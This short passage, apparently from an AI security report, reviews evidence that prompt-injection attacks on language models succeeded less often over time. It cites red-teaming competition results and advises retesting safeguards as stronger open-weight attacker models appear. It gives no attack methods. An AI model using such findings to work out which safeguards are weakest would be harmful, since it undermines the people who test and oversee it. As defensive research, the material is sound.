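Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that training methods improved during 2025 and that prompt injections succeeded less often over time. In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with that trend. The two competitions used different scenarios and rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

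Attackers also gain access to stronger models after a system is in service. A safeguard that held against the best open-weight attacker in January may face a much better one by autumn. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.
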